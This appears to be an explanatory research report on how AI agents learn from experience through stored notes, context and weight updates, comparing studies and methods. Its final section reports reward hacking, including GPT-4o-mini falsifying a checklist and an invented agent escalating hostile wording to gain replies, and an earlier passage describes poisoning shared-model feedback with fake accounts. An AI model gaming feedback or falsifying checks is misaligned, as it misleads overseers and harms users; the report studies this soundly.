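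Revising notes works only if the result shows whether the note was right. In poker, an agent can play well and lose because of the cards, and ReHarness gained almost nothing there. ReHarness also has to keep the full record of every attempt to check its notes. One run of Continual Learning Bench with Opus 4.8 cost about $254 using ReHarness, compared with $314 using full history. Showing the agent only the five most relevant past attempts, without any notes, cost $85 and gave a gain of 16.5%.

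Jung and colleagues tested a wider range of memory systems, running ten models on a simulated month of office work with 346 requests. They ran Claude Code and Hermes without memory, with built-in memory, and with built-in memory plus an external system such as Mem0. Memory raised scores in all 70 comparisons, by 4 to 30 points. The agents without memory could still search transcripts of earlier sessions, so the benefit over an agent with no access to them may be larger. Gemini 3.7 Flash used this search far more than the other models and had the highest scores without memory. It apparently recovered rules from earlier sessions that nobody had written down for it.

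Adding an external system to the built-in memory was less reliable and lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases. Jung and colleagues ran each combination only once, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. They also did not test full history, so it is unclear whether these memory systems would have beaten it.

How well a memory works also depends on the model that writes the notes. Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the first 20 days of the simulated month, using the memory systems it would later work with. After training, 40.6% of the facts it stored in one of these systems mentioned one of the office's five procedural rules, up from 23.6%. On the last ten days, which were held out of training, its accuracy with Claude Code and Mem0 rose from 10.1% to 21.8%. But its accuracy without any memory also rose, from 9.2% to 16.8%, so much of the improvement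 came from handling requests better rather than keeping better notes.

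## Can a model's weights be updated while it is in use?

Yes, and at least one company does it routinely. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. Cursor trains each version on users' responses to the previous one. But an update can make a model forget what it already knew. In a July 2026 experiment, a model learned 20 facts one after another and then answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. With better training examples, it answered 46% correctly.

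### From logged attempts to changed weights

Suppose a company's agent books train tickets for staff, and the company wants the model to learn from last week's bookings. Engineers first choose which attempts to train on. They might drop those that failed because the railway's website was down, since the agent didn't cause those failures.

They then have to assign credit, which means deciding how much each action contributed to the result. If an attempt took twelve actions and ended with a ticket for the wrong day, the mistake may have been the third action. The simplest methods give all twelve actions the same credit and rely on a large number of attempts. Harmless actions also occur in successful attempts, so their credit roughly cancels out, while the mistake occurs mostly in failures.

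Next, software computes the update. In policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, the change to the weights is

change in θ = η · credit · ∇ log π_θ(action | context)

where η is the step size and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the weights would have to move to make the action more likely. Suppose a single weight w determines whether the agent checks the date before booking, with probability 1/(1 + e^−w). At w = 0 the probability is 50% and the gradient is 0.5. If the agent checks the date, the credit is +1 and the step size is 1, w rises to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. With a credit of −1, the probability would fall to 38%. In a real model, the software does this for millions or billions of weights at once.

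Engineers then test the changed model on bookings that were not in its training data, and on unrelated tasks that the update might have made it worse at. If the results are good, they release it, often to a few users first, and keep the old weights so they can switch back if necessary.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A reward of 1 means little if the model nearly always gets it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, therefore has the model attempt each task several times and compares the results. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean:

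+0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5

The update applies each attempt's advantage to every token in that attempt, which makes the first and fourth attempts more likely and the other two less likely. The original method also divides each advantage by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages would become +1 and −1. It also limits how far one update can change the probabilities.

If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. GRPO therefore works best on tasks that the model sometimes solves. It also needs repeated attempts from the same starting point, which are easy to arrange in a simulation but not with a real customer who wants only one ticket.

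### Small adapters

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method from Hu and colleagues, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of weights W, the model uses

W + s · B · A

where s is a fixed scale and A and B are much smaller tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.8% as many. The product B · A is as large as W, so it can change every entry, but only in patterns that the two small tables can express.

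A provider can keep the adapter separate and load it for one customer, or add it permanently to W.

### A model that teaches itself

In self-distillation, a model with extra information teaches the same model without it. Take the delivery interface from the beginning of this report, which accepts only dates such as 2026-12-03. The "teacher" has a note about the format in its context, and the "student" doesn't. Suppose the teacher gives a 90% probability to starting the date with "2026" and 10% to starting it with "03", while the student gives them 20% and 80%. One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

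Σ p_student · ln(p_student / p_teacher) = 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

Training adjusts the student's weights to bring this number towards zero, which it reaches when the two sets of probabilities match. The student then uses the right format without the note. Self-distillation needs no reward and gives the student a target for every token instead of one score for a whole attempt. But if the note is wrong, the student learns the error.

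*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this with training a model to imitate its own logs. The agent had made repeated attempts at 749 software tasks. Imitating the logs raised the model's success rate only from 5.3% to 8.0%, perhaps because the logs contain many mistakes. For distillation, a teacher read the whole record, then wrote what it would now do at each recorded step. Training on these decisions raised the success rate to 51.4%, without any further attempts at the tasks.

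A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, reached 17.7% and used 9.6 times as many attempts. In both cases the model had already practised the tasks, so the figures show how much it retained, not how well it would do on new tasks.

### One problem, one environment or every user

How an update works depends on who will use the changed weights. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called TTT-Discover to train a model on a single problem. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft method for learning from one user's environment. Cursor trains a model that all its users share.

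| | TTT-Discover | Online Experiential Learning | Cursor's Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the update | Solve one problem | Do better in one environment | Serve every user better |
| Feedback | A program's score for each solution | Text describing the result of each action | Users' responses to the model's work |
| Update interval | After every 512 attempts | After a round of play, followed by 20 or 100 training steps | About every five hours |
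| What people keep | The best solution | The trained model | The latest version of the model |

### Training on a single problem

One form of test-time training changes a model's weights for the problem it is trying to solve. In TTT-Discover, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 solutions in each of 50 rounds, and a program scores them. After each round, the software updates a rank-32 adapter once. Like AlphaEvolve, TTT-Discover starts many attempts from promising earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say a run costs about $500.

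Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a record-breaking solution only has to appear once. TTT-Discover therefore uses

advantage = e^(βR) / mean(e^(βR)) − 1

where R is an attempt's reward and a higher β puts more emphasis on the best attempts. Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the mean would give advantages of −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. With β = 2, this formula gives −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.46, so the update encourages only the best attempt. The full method also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

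The table compares the results with the best human results and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training. TriMul was a competition to write a fast program for an operation used in predicting protein structures. The other rows are mathematical bounds, which the model had to improve by constructing a function that proves a better value.

| | Best human | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
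|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul on an A100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 4,531 | 9,220 | 2,198 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |

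TTT-Discover beat the frozen model on all five, but the weight updates may not explain the whole improvement. The frozen model started every attempt from scratch, while TTT-Discover could build on earlier solutions. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, is a closer comparison because it also reuses earlier solutions but doesn't train the model. With the same model and number of attempts, it reached 0.380965 on Erdős' problem and 1.50719 on the first inequality, both worse than TTT-Discover's results. But OpenEvolve's prompts grew so long that many of its responses were cut off at the context limit.

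TTT-Discover did not win on every task. AlphaEvolve's bound for the second inequality, 0.9610, is better. In another chip-programming competition, TTT-Discover's entry was not significantly faster than the best human one.

Nobody needs the adapted model once the search is over, so it doesn't matter if training has made it worse at other tasks. Computing time matters more. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), each run of a related method with an 8-billion-parameter model took about 32 hours on one graphics processor to make 384 attempts. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) reduces the computation by training only a small model that proposes high-level changes, rather than the larger one that writes the solutions.

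### Learning one environment from text

A user's software seldom returns a score, but it often returns text such as an error message. Online Experiential Learning uses such text to update the weights in rounds. In each round, the model works in the environment while the software logs what happens. The model then reads the logs and writes down general lessons. Self-distillation trains it to act as it would with the lessons, even when it can't see them. The improved model then returns to the environment to start the next round.

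Dong and colleagues tested this on two text games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3×3 grid with two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck against a wall. After each move, the player gets a text description of the result.

Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, from 7.3% to 31.1% on Frozen Lake. A 4-billion-parameter model went from 7.5% to 21.4% on Sokoban in the first round, and both models improved further in later rounds. The written lessons were essential, since the trained Sokoban model reached only 7.8% when its teacher had the raw logs instead. The lessons also had to suit the model. On Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B reached only 22.7% with lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B.

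Dong and colleagues tested the models on new game maps, so the models had learned more than the solutions to particular maps. But the games are tiny, and each round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 samples of play. A single customer may not produce that much experience with one piece of software before the software changes.

### Learning from every user

Cursor first trained a model on live use for Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the user will accept, showing a suggestion earns on average

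0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The policy gradient formula assumes that the attempts came from the current version of the model. After an update, the existing logs are from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new version to collect data from it. In September 2025, releasing a version of Tab and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

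The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, users who had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79 and still accept about 30, so nearly all the benefit would come from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

Composer does longer programming tasks, which makes its feedback less direct. In each five-hour cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, turns their responses into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the result. In an A/B test, which gave different users different versions at the same time, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and outsiders can't check the results. Cursor has since released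 a newer model, Composer 2.5.

This is still unusual. Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers released new models only every few months. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft documents described earlier do not indicate that any of the three now offers continuous weight updates.

### Why an update can damage earlier abilities

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps with one can harm another. Suppose a tiny network calculates y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has learned weights of 1 and 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. Engineers then train it on a new example, in which (1, 0) should give 3. This raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so (1, 1) now gives 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new example alone does not produce them.

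Severe damage of this kind is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers have studied it since the 1980s. Engineers can reduce it by mixing old examples into the training data or by keeping updates small. Dong and colleagues found that the source of the training text also matters. On a separate test of following instructions, the student's accuracy stayed close to its original level after training on its own responses but clearly declined after training on the teacher's. A model already assigns high probability to its own responses, so learning from them may require smaller changes to its weights.

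*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) studied forgetting with SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. Software trains an adapter on these statements, then tests whether the model can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the lists that lead to the best answers, so the model learns by trial and error how to write useful training material.

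Training on the passage left Qwen2.5-7B at 33.5%, barely above its original 32.7%. Training on statements the model wrote itself gave 39.7%, and two rounds of reinforcement learning raised this to 47.0%. The wording of the request mattered as much as reinforcement learning. When the researchers asked the model to rewrite the passage in several ways, training on the rewrites gave 49.4% without reinforcement learning and 55.6% with it.

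Zweiger and colleagues then updated a model on eight passages in a row and retested it on the earlier passages after each update. Its accuracy on those passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL had no mechanism to prevent this decline. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check for forgetting that accepts each proposed update, scales it down or rejects it.

### Twenty facts, one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested a longer sequence. They invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and trained Qwen3-4B on 20 of them. They trained a new adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before moving on to the next. The questions required the model to use a fact as well as repeat it, for example by working out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

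The table shows how many questions about the first 19 facts the model answered correctly after learning the twentieth. The varied examples included rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. All the distillation methods used the questions and instructions from these examples, but not the prepared answers.

| Training for every fact | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
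| Distillation on the teacher's responses | 13% |
| Distillation on the student's own responses | 27% or 31%, depending on how the training measured the difference from the teacher |
| 24 varied examples with answers | 46% |

With a second set of facts, repeated statements gave 2.9% and varied examples gave 36.8%. Direct training on examples beat distillation here but had almost no effect in Gou and colleagues' experiment, probably because O'Neill and colleagues trained on correct answers, while Gou and colleagues trained on logs of an agent's attempts.

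Whether the model remembered a fact depended mainly on how it learned later facts. In a separate test, the researchers trained the model on one fact and then on ten more. It still answered 44% to 48% of questions about the first fact when the later ones came with varied examples, but only 8% to 9% when they came as repeated statements. How the model had learned the first fact made no clear difference.

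The model may have kept some trace of facts it could no longer use. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact it had learned from repeated statements, but a median of 69% of the increase in the original statement's log-probability remained. More than two-thirds of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later, so newer facts may have interfered with older ones. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten facts.

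They also tried to keep the updates separate by making each adapter respond to different patterns in its input. This reduced the overlap between adapters but did not clearly improve the model's memory. Repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may explain some of the extra forgetting. Since the facts were meant to contradict what the model had already learned, ordinary new information might be easier to retain.

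### Obstacles in ordinary use

A user's response is a rough guide to quality. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system, similar to Cursor's, that counts a code suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who stops to answer the phone gives the same feedback as one who dislikes the code. Averaging over many users reduces such random errors, and Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress at all.

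Averaging doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction. Someone with thousands of accounts could accept insecure code and reject safe code, and an update to a shared model could then make it suggest insecure code to everyone. A provider can limit how much each account contributes or look for suspicious patterns, but an attacker may try to resemble ordinary users. A private adapter would confine the damage to one customer, though there would be less data to average out mistakes.

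Learning from use can also conflict with privacy. In Online Experiential Learning, the company that trains the model doesn't need access to the user's software, but it needs the logs. A business's logs might contain customers' names, private code or passwords, which the model could learn and later reproduce. Deleting a log after training doesn't remove its effect on the weights. The company can remove personal details before training, but it may miss some or delete information that the model needs.

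The cost of updating a model's weights is easier to justify when the problem is valuable or the result will serve many users. Paying $500 for a faster program that thousands of chips will run may be worthwhile, but few people would pay that for one answer. Each round of reinforcement learning in SEAL required 750 small training runs and took about six hours on two H100 chips. Giving thousands of customers separate adapters would take less memory than giving them separate models, but each adapter would still need training and testing.

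Every update also creates an untested model. Cursor runs automatic tests before each release, but a two-week security review can't fit into a five-hour cycle. A release every five hours would mean 144 new versions in a 30-day month. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed, there would be a 76% chance of at least one such fault reaching users that month.

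Small losses are also hard to detect. Reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 49% one takes roughly 40,000 attempts with each version. Cursor may get that many in a short time, but a company with a private model that handles a few hundred tasks a week would need years.

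## Is stored context enough, or must the weights change?

For an agent that keeps working in one environment, stored context alone can provide most of the benefit. In November 2026, Mirtaheri and colleagues compared stored context with weight updates on the same tasks. A record of earlier attempts raised a small model's success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, while weight updates alone raised it to 37.0%. Using both gave 51.6%, but the 2.2-point gain over stored context alone may be due to chance. The case for weight updates is stronger when a model has to change its habits or when its experience no longer fits into the context.

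### The case for context

In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared in-context learning to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens of context can amount to days of human learning. He thought that this, combined with the broad knowledge and skills a model gets from training, "may just be enough" for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he wasn't certain.

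Amodei's main example was programming. A new employee may need six months to understand a company's code, while a model can read the code into its context and start work. He described longer contexts as an engineering problem, because developers have to train models on long texts and find enough memory to run them. Anthropic is also working on models that learn on the job. He saw a good chance of success within a year or two, but expected to get "most of the way there without it". Anthropic sells models with fixed weights, so he has a commercial interest in this view.

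The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that programming is unusual because the code serves as an external memory. His video editors spend months learning his tastes and those of his audience. A model might do "a seven-out-of-ten job" of choosing clips from a transcript, but he has no way to help it improve as he would with an employee. Amodei answered that a capable enough system could read the history of edits, look up how viewers reacted and question the staff. Their disagreement is partly about how much of an editor's knowledge a model could get by reading and asking.

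Patel had already called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in the subtitle of a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that either models will soon learn on the job or AGI is not imminent. He also wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. None of these arguments requires the weights to change. A model whose notes made it as useful as an editor with six months' experience would meet Patel's objection.

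### The case for changing the weights

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, wants agents that never stop learning. He founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so agents have to keep updating their approximations of it. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

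Patel interviewed Sutton in 2025 and summarized his position in the description of the episode, *Richard Sutton*. In Patel's words, language models "aren't capable of learning on-the-job", so they will need a new architecture however large they become. The new kind of agent would learn as it went along, without a separate training phase. This proposal goes well beyond Cursor's approach of adding weight updates to existing models.

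In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in more detail against relying on context. Experience changes a frozen model's input, but not the function the model applies to it. They therefore distinguish an agent that only acts and collects observations from one that gets better at predicting how the environment will respond.

But a fixed function can make better predictions when it has more data. Suppose a program estimates the chance that a coin lands heads as

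(heads + 1) / (flips + 2)

The program's code never changes, but its estimate moves from 50% with no data to 60% after 60 heads in 100 flips. If somebody deletes the record, the estimate returns to 50%. If the program can read only the last ten flips, its estimate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points, even after a million flips. A note of the total heads and total flips would fix this. The limit on context therefore matters most when experience is hard to summarize in a short note.

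Amayuelas and colleagues accept part of this objection. They agree that in-context learning can give a system predictions about its environment and improve them from current observations. But they think curiosity also requires the agent to choose actions because it expects to learn from them and to keep what it learns after the context ends, and that in-context learning provides neither.

Neither requirement rules out frozen weights. Amayuelas and colleagues themselves cite WorldLLM as meeting all four conditions, and it revises written hypotheses about its environment without changing the model. Murphy's Model Discovery Agent also chooses experiments for which its formulas predict different results. Amayuelas and colleagues are more cautious in their claim about weights than in their criticism of current agents. They argue that because memory works only through a limited context, weight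 updates "may be needed for learning to last" at scale, but they present no experiment to test this.

### The same tasks with context, training or both

Mirtaheri and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B, with its reasoning mode off, 109 tasks in four environments. The tasks in each environment had something in common that the agent could learn. The agent fixed problems in xarray, a Python library; managed files through AppWorld, a set of simulated apps; measured temperatures and melting points in ScienceWorld; and corrected faulty queries to one financial database.

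Only the agent's first 16 attempts at each task counted towards the score, and a second round of 16 gave it more experience. After each round, the attempts and their results went into the context, the weights or both. The researchers repeated the procedure with five random task orders.

They updated the weights by training a small adapter with GRPO, which makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely. They also compared four ways of choosing which past attempts to include in the agent's context. The best one kept a full transcript of one successful attempt per task and added transcripts until the next one would not fit within 75,776 tokens. The table shows the average success rates with this method.

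| | No adaptation | GRPO alone | Context alone | Context and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray, 22 tasks | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| AppWorld, 21 tasks | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| ScienceWorld, 22 tasks | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Database, 44 tasks | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average, with standard error | 28.8% ± 0.4 | 37.0% ± 0.7 | 49.4% ± 1.0 | 51.6% ± 1.3 |

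The standard error estimates how much an average would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with five other task orders. With context alone, the five orders gave 51.6%, 50.3%, 46.4%, 47.5% and 51.1%. Their standard deviation is 2.3 points, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 1.0 point. The standard error doesn't cover uncertainty about other tasks or models.

Context alone beat GRPO alone in all five orders, by 12.4 points on average. The gain from adding GRPO to the context is much less certain. It changed the score by −0.6, +2.5, +0.4, +6.7 and +2.3 points in the same five orders, so more than half of the total gain comes from a single order. The average gain is 2.3 points (standard error 1.3, 95% confidence interval about −1.2 to +5.7). The combination was also the best of 14 methods, and picking the winner after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its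 advantage.

Other comparisons make it more likely that GRPO helps. It raised the average by 1.1 to 6.3 points with all four ways of choosing past attempts. In two larger environments, which the researchers tested with one task order each, it added 4.3 and 6.4 points.

For a method that kept both successful and failed attempts, training raised the success rate from 43.5% to 49.8%, a gain of 6.3 points. Keeping only successful attempts gave 49.4% without any training, so choosing better examples helped almost as much as changing the weights.

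The kind of weight update also mattered. In one form of self-distillation, the model learned from a copy of itself that had access to a successful attempt or feedback. Used alone, this method scored 27.1%, slightly below the model without adaptation. Combining it with stored context raised the average score with two of the four selection methods and lowered it with the other two.

### Fewer lookups, but also fewer checks

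With past attempts in its context, the agent repeated less work. It searched the xarray code less often, almost stopped looking up documentation in AppWorld, and spent fewer turns surveying the rooms in ScienceWorld. Even its successful attempts took fewer turns than those of the agent without adaptation.

As the agent completed more tasks in the database environment, it also became more likely to submit a correction without testing it. It had five turns per task, in which it could run trial queries before submitting. The layout of the tables stays the same across tasks, so the agent could reuse what it knew about them, but it couldn't tell from an old transcript whether a new correction would work, so it still needed the trials. Fewer attempts ended without a submission, so the agent produced more correct answers than before, but also more wrong ones.

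When the researchers added GRPO, the agent's use of trial queries first declined in the same way, then recovered towards its original level. The agent also became more likely to repeat a test after changing the xarray code and to read back the data it had changed in AppWorld, but it didn't go back to the repeated lookups. GRPO may have had this effect because it rewards what works on the current task, even when the examples in the context suggest a shortcut. Self-distillation didn't restore the checks as consistently. Mirtaheri and colleagues suspect that its teacher, which also relies on examples in its context, may take the same shortcuts.

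A check helps only if its result reveals the mistake. One database task asked for the total quantity of items in orders whose latest status was "A". With context and GRPO, all 16 attempts included a trial query, but only two succeeded. With context and self-distillation, no attempt included a trial query, but six succeeded. In one GRPO attempt, the trial query returned 9, and the agent submitted the same query. The query was wrong because it didn't specify which record to use when two had the same time, but 9 looked plausible.

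In another task, the agent had to count loans in two categories. Agents with context, GRPO, self-distillation or no adaptation failed all 16 attempts. In the attempts the paper describes, the grader rejected the answer because it required the two rows in a particular order, which the instructions hadn't specified and no trial query could have revealed.

It's hard to say how much the checks contributed. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people. In one attempt with context alone, it asked each roommate for $31.25. In one with GRPO added, it requested the correct amount, $29.75, and read the requests back before finishing, but the amount was already correct before this check. All 16 attempts with GRPO succeeded, compared with 10 without it, but only seven of the 16 read the requests back.

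Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the higher scores. To find out, they would have to require checks in some runs and prevent them in others. An instruction such as "run a trial query before you submit" might restore the checks without training, but they didn't test one.

They did test what each part of the agent had retained by removing either the adapter or the stored attempts from agents that had used both, for one task order. On the xarray tasks, one of these agents succeeded 43.8% of the time with both, 32.1% with the adapter alone and 23.6% with the stored attempts alone. In AppWorld, the stored attempts alone preserved most of the performance, while the adapter alone did worse than the original model. The agents had already seen these tasks, so the scores may partly reflect memorized solutions.

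### When the subject or the facts change

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the prompt was insufficient in most of their settings. For their main tests, they taught Qwen3-8B in stages, usually with 500 selected examples per stage, using either correct answers or rewards based on them. After each stage, they also tested the model on material from other stages.

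The prompt-based methods included ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice, and GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. The methods that changed the weights included GRPO, self-distillation and ordinary training on correct answers.

| What changed | Changing the prompt | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject, from tool use to finance to biology | GEPA improved quickly at finance, then lost nearly all of the gain during the biology stage | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects |
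| Facts on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026 | GEPA learned the most new facts but did worse on unchanged ones | GRPO learned some new facts and largely preserved the others |
| The year of company reports used to predict share prices | GEPA and ACE did worse on later years | Self-distillation did better on later years, while GRPO did worse |
| A simulated Gmail account, as the agent worked in it | ACE raised success on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5% | Training on a larger model's successful attempts raised success from 0% to 40.0% |

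The two results for Gmail aren't directly comparable, because ACE used a 32-billion-parameter model and the training used an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers built ACE's playbook without setting aside tasks for testing, so ACE's result may not apply to new tasks.

Prompts may still be able to retain old knowledge, despite GEPA's loss in finance. The experiment passed a single prompt from one stage to the next, and GEPA rewrote it for biology. An engineer could have saved the finance prompt and reused it for finance questions, although the system would have to recognize which prompt each question needed. Saving a prompt takes almost no space, while weight updates need another method to protect old skills.

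The results on changing facts are less clear than they appear in the table. There were only 50 questions about unchanged facts, so GEPA's decline on them, from 0.32 to 0.26, amounts to about three questions. Some of the Wikipedia changes were only in formatting. When Harrington and colleagues removed these and gave partial credit, self-distillation no longer made answers about unchanged facts worse, but it didn't teach the model the new facts either. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last group of new facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. These figures come from a single run. A web search may be a better way to find a fact that changed last month.

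The share-price results are weaker still. Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years, where guessing would give about 50%. But each year had only 50 test reports, so a single year's score has a margin of error of about 14 points.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Mirtaheri and colleagues test whether past attempts help with the next task in the same environment. Harrington and colleagues also test whether the model can still do everything it learned in earlier stages, and an agent can do well on the first test but badly on this one.

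The two studies also give the model different kinds of context. Harrington and colleagues used GEPA and ACE, which condense experience into instructions or advice, and didn't test replaying complete attempts. The method that succeeded for Mirtaheri and colleagues does replay complete attempts, though they didn't test changing facts. Harrington and colleagues also found that stored experience helped in Gmail, their setting most similar to Mirtaheri and colleagues' environments.

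Mirtaheri and colleagues found similar problems when they moved stored attempts between environments. Attempts from any of the other three environments improved success on xarray but reduced it in AppWorld. A system that works in several environments therefore has to choose which memories to show the model.

The results differ most clearly for self-distillation, which was among the best methods in one study and slightly harmful on its own in the other. But the procedures also differed. Harrington and colleagues used the model from the previous stage as the teacher, which discourages large changes, while Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the teacher extra information about the current task. Both papers also test a method called SDPO, but the name refers to a different training procedure in each, so those results aren't comparable either.

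Earlier research doesn't consistently favor either stored context or weight updates. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite one study in which improving prompts beat reinforcement learning on fixed training data, and another in which weight updates beat in-context learning when the model had to follow deliberately difficult instructions.

### What counts as learning, and what works

Part of the debate is about the word "learning". Amodei says "real learning" happens in context, while Harrington and colleagues contrast prompt-based methods with "actual learning". If an agent stops sending dates in the wrong format because it has a note about the right one, Amodei would say it has learned, but someone who reserves the word for weight changes would not. No experiment can settle this, because both would expect the same behavior from the agent.

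Experiments can show which method works for which kind of change. Stored context works well for specific facts about an environment, such as the layout of a private database. Habits are harder to change this way because the stored attempts may contain the bad habit. In the database tasks, training with GRPO restored the habit of running trial queries, although a direct instruction might have done so with less compute.

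The evidence is thinnest for experience that no longer fits in the context. When Mirtaheri and colleagues stored failed attempts as well as successful ones, 75,776 tokens held attempts at about six earlier xarray tasks, or roughly 12,000 tokens per task. At that rate, the million tokens Amodei mentioned would hold about 85 tasks. An agent that handled four tasks a day would fill this context in about a month, whereas Patel compares models with an editor who has had six months to learn. The agent would then have to discard some of its experience, summarize it, retrieve only the relevant parts or train on it.

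In the main experiment, the database sequence was the longest, with 44 tasks, and the only one in which GRPO alone did at least as well as the best context method (33.1% versus 32.7%). This is at most weak evidence that weight updates become more useful as experience accumulates, because the difference is far smaller than the standard errors and the environments differ in more than the number of tasks.

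## What happens when the feedback is a poor guide?

Trial and error improves whatever the feedback measures, so an agent's scores can rise while its work gets worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without any change to the model's weights. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4o-mini falsified a checklist in 2% of the runs in which it could see its earlier attempts and their scores. It never did so in 10,000 separate attempts, so a test made up of single attempts would have missed the behavior.

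### Posts that get more replies

Suppose a local news site asks an agent to write a post about a bus lane and get as many replies as possible. The agent publishes a version, checks how many replies it got, and writes another. The numbers in the table are invented. The last column is a careful reader's rating, which the agent never sees.

| Version | Replies | Hostility, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "The council votes on the Mill Road bus lane tonight." | 12 | 0 |
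| "Will the council give Mill Road to the buses tonight?" | 19 | 1 |
| "The council is giving away Mill Road, and nobody asked you." | 34 | 4 |
| "The council thinks you're too stupid to notice it stealing Mill Road." | 71 | 9 |

Angry people reply more often, so hostile wording increases the number of replies. Each version therefore scores higher than the last on the site's own measure, even though nobody asked for hostility.

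The site could subtract a penalty for hostility:

score = replies − c × hostility

With c = 5, the four versions score 12, 14, 14 and 26, so the most hostile one still wins. It stops winning only when c is above 6.5, and with c = 10 the neutral first version is best. Somebody also has to measure the hostility, and if the site uses software that doesn't recognise sarcasm, the next versions may become sarcastic instead.

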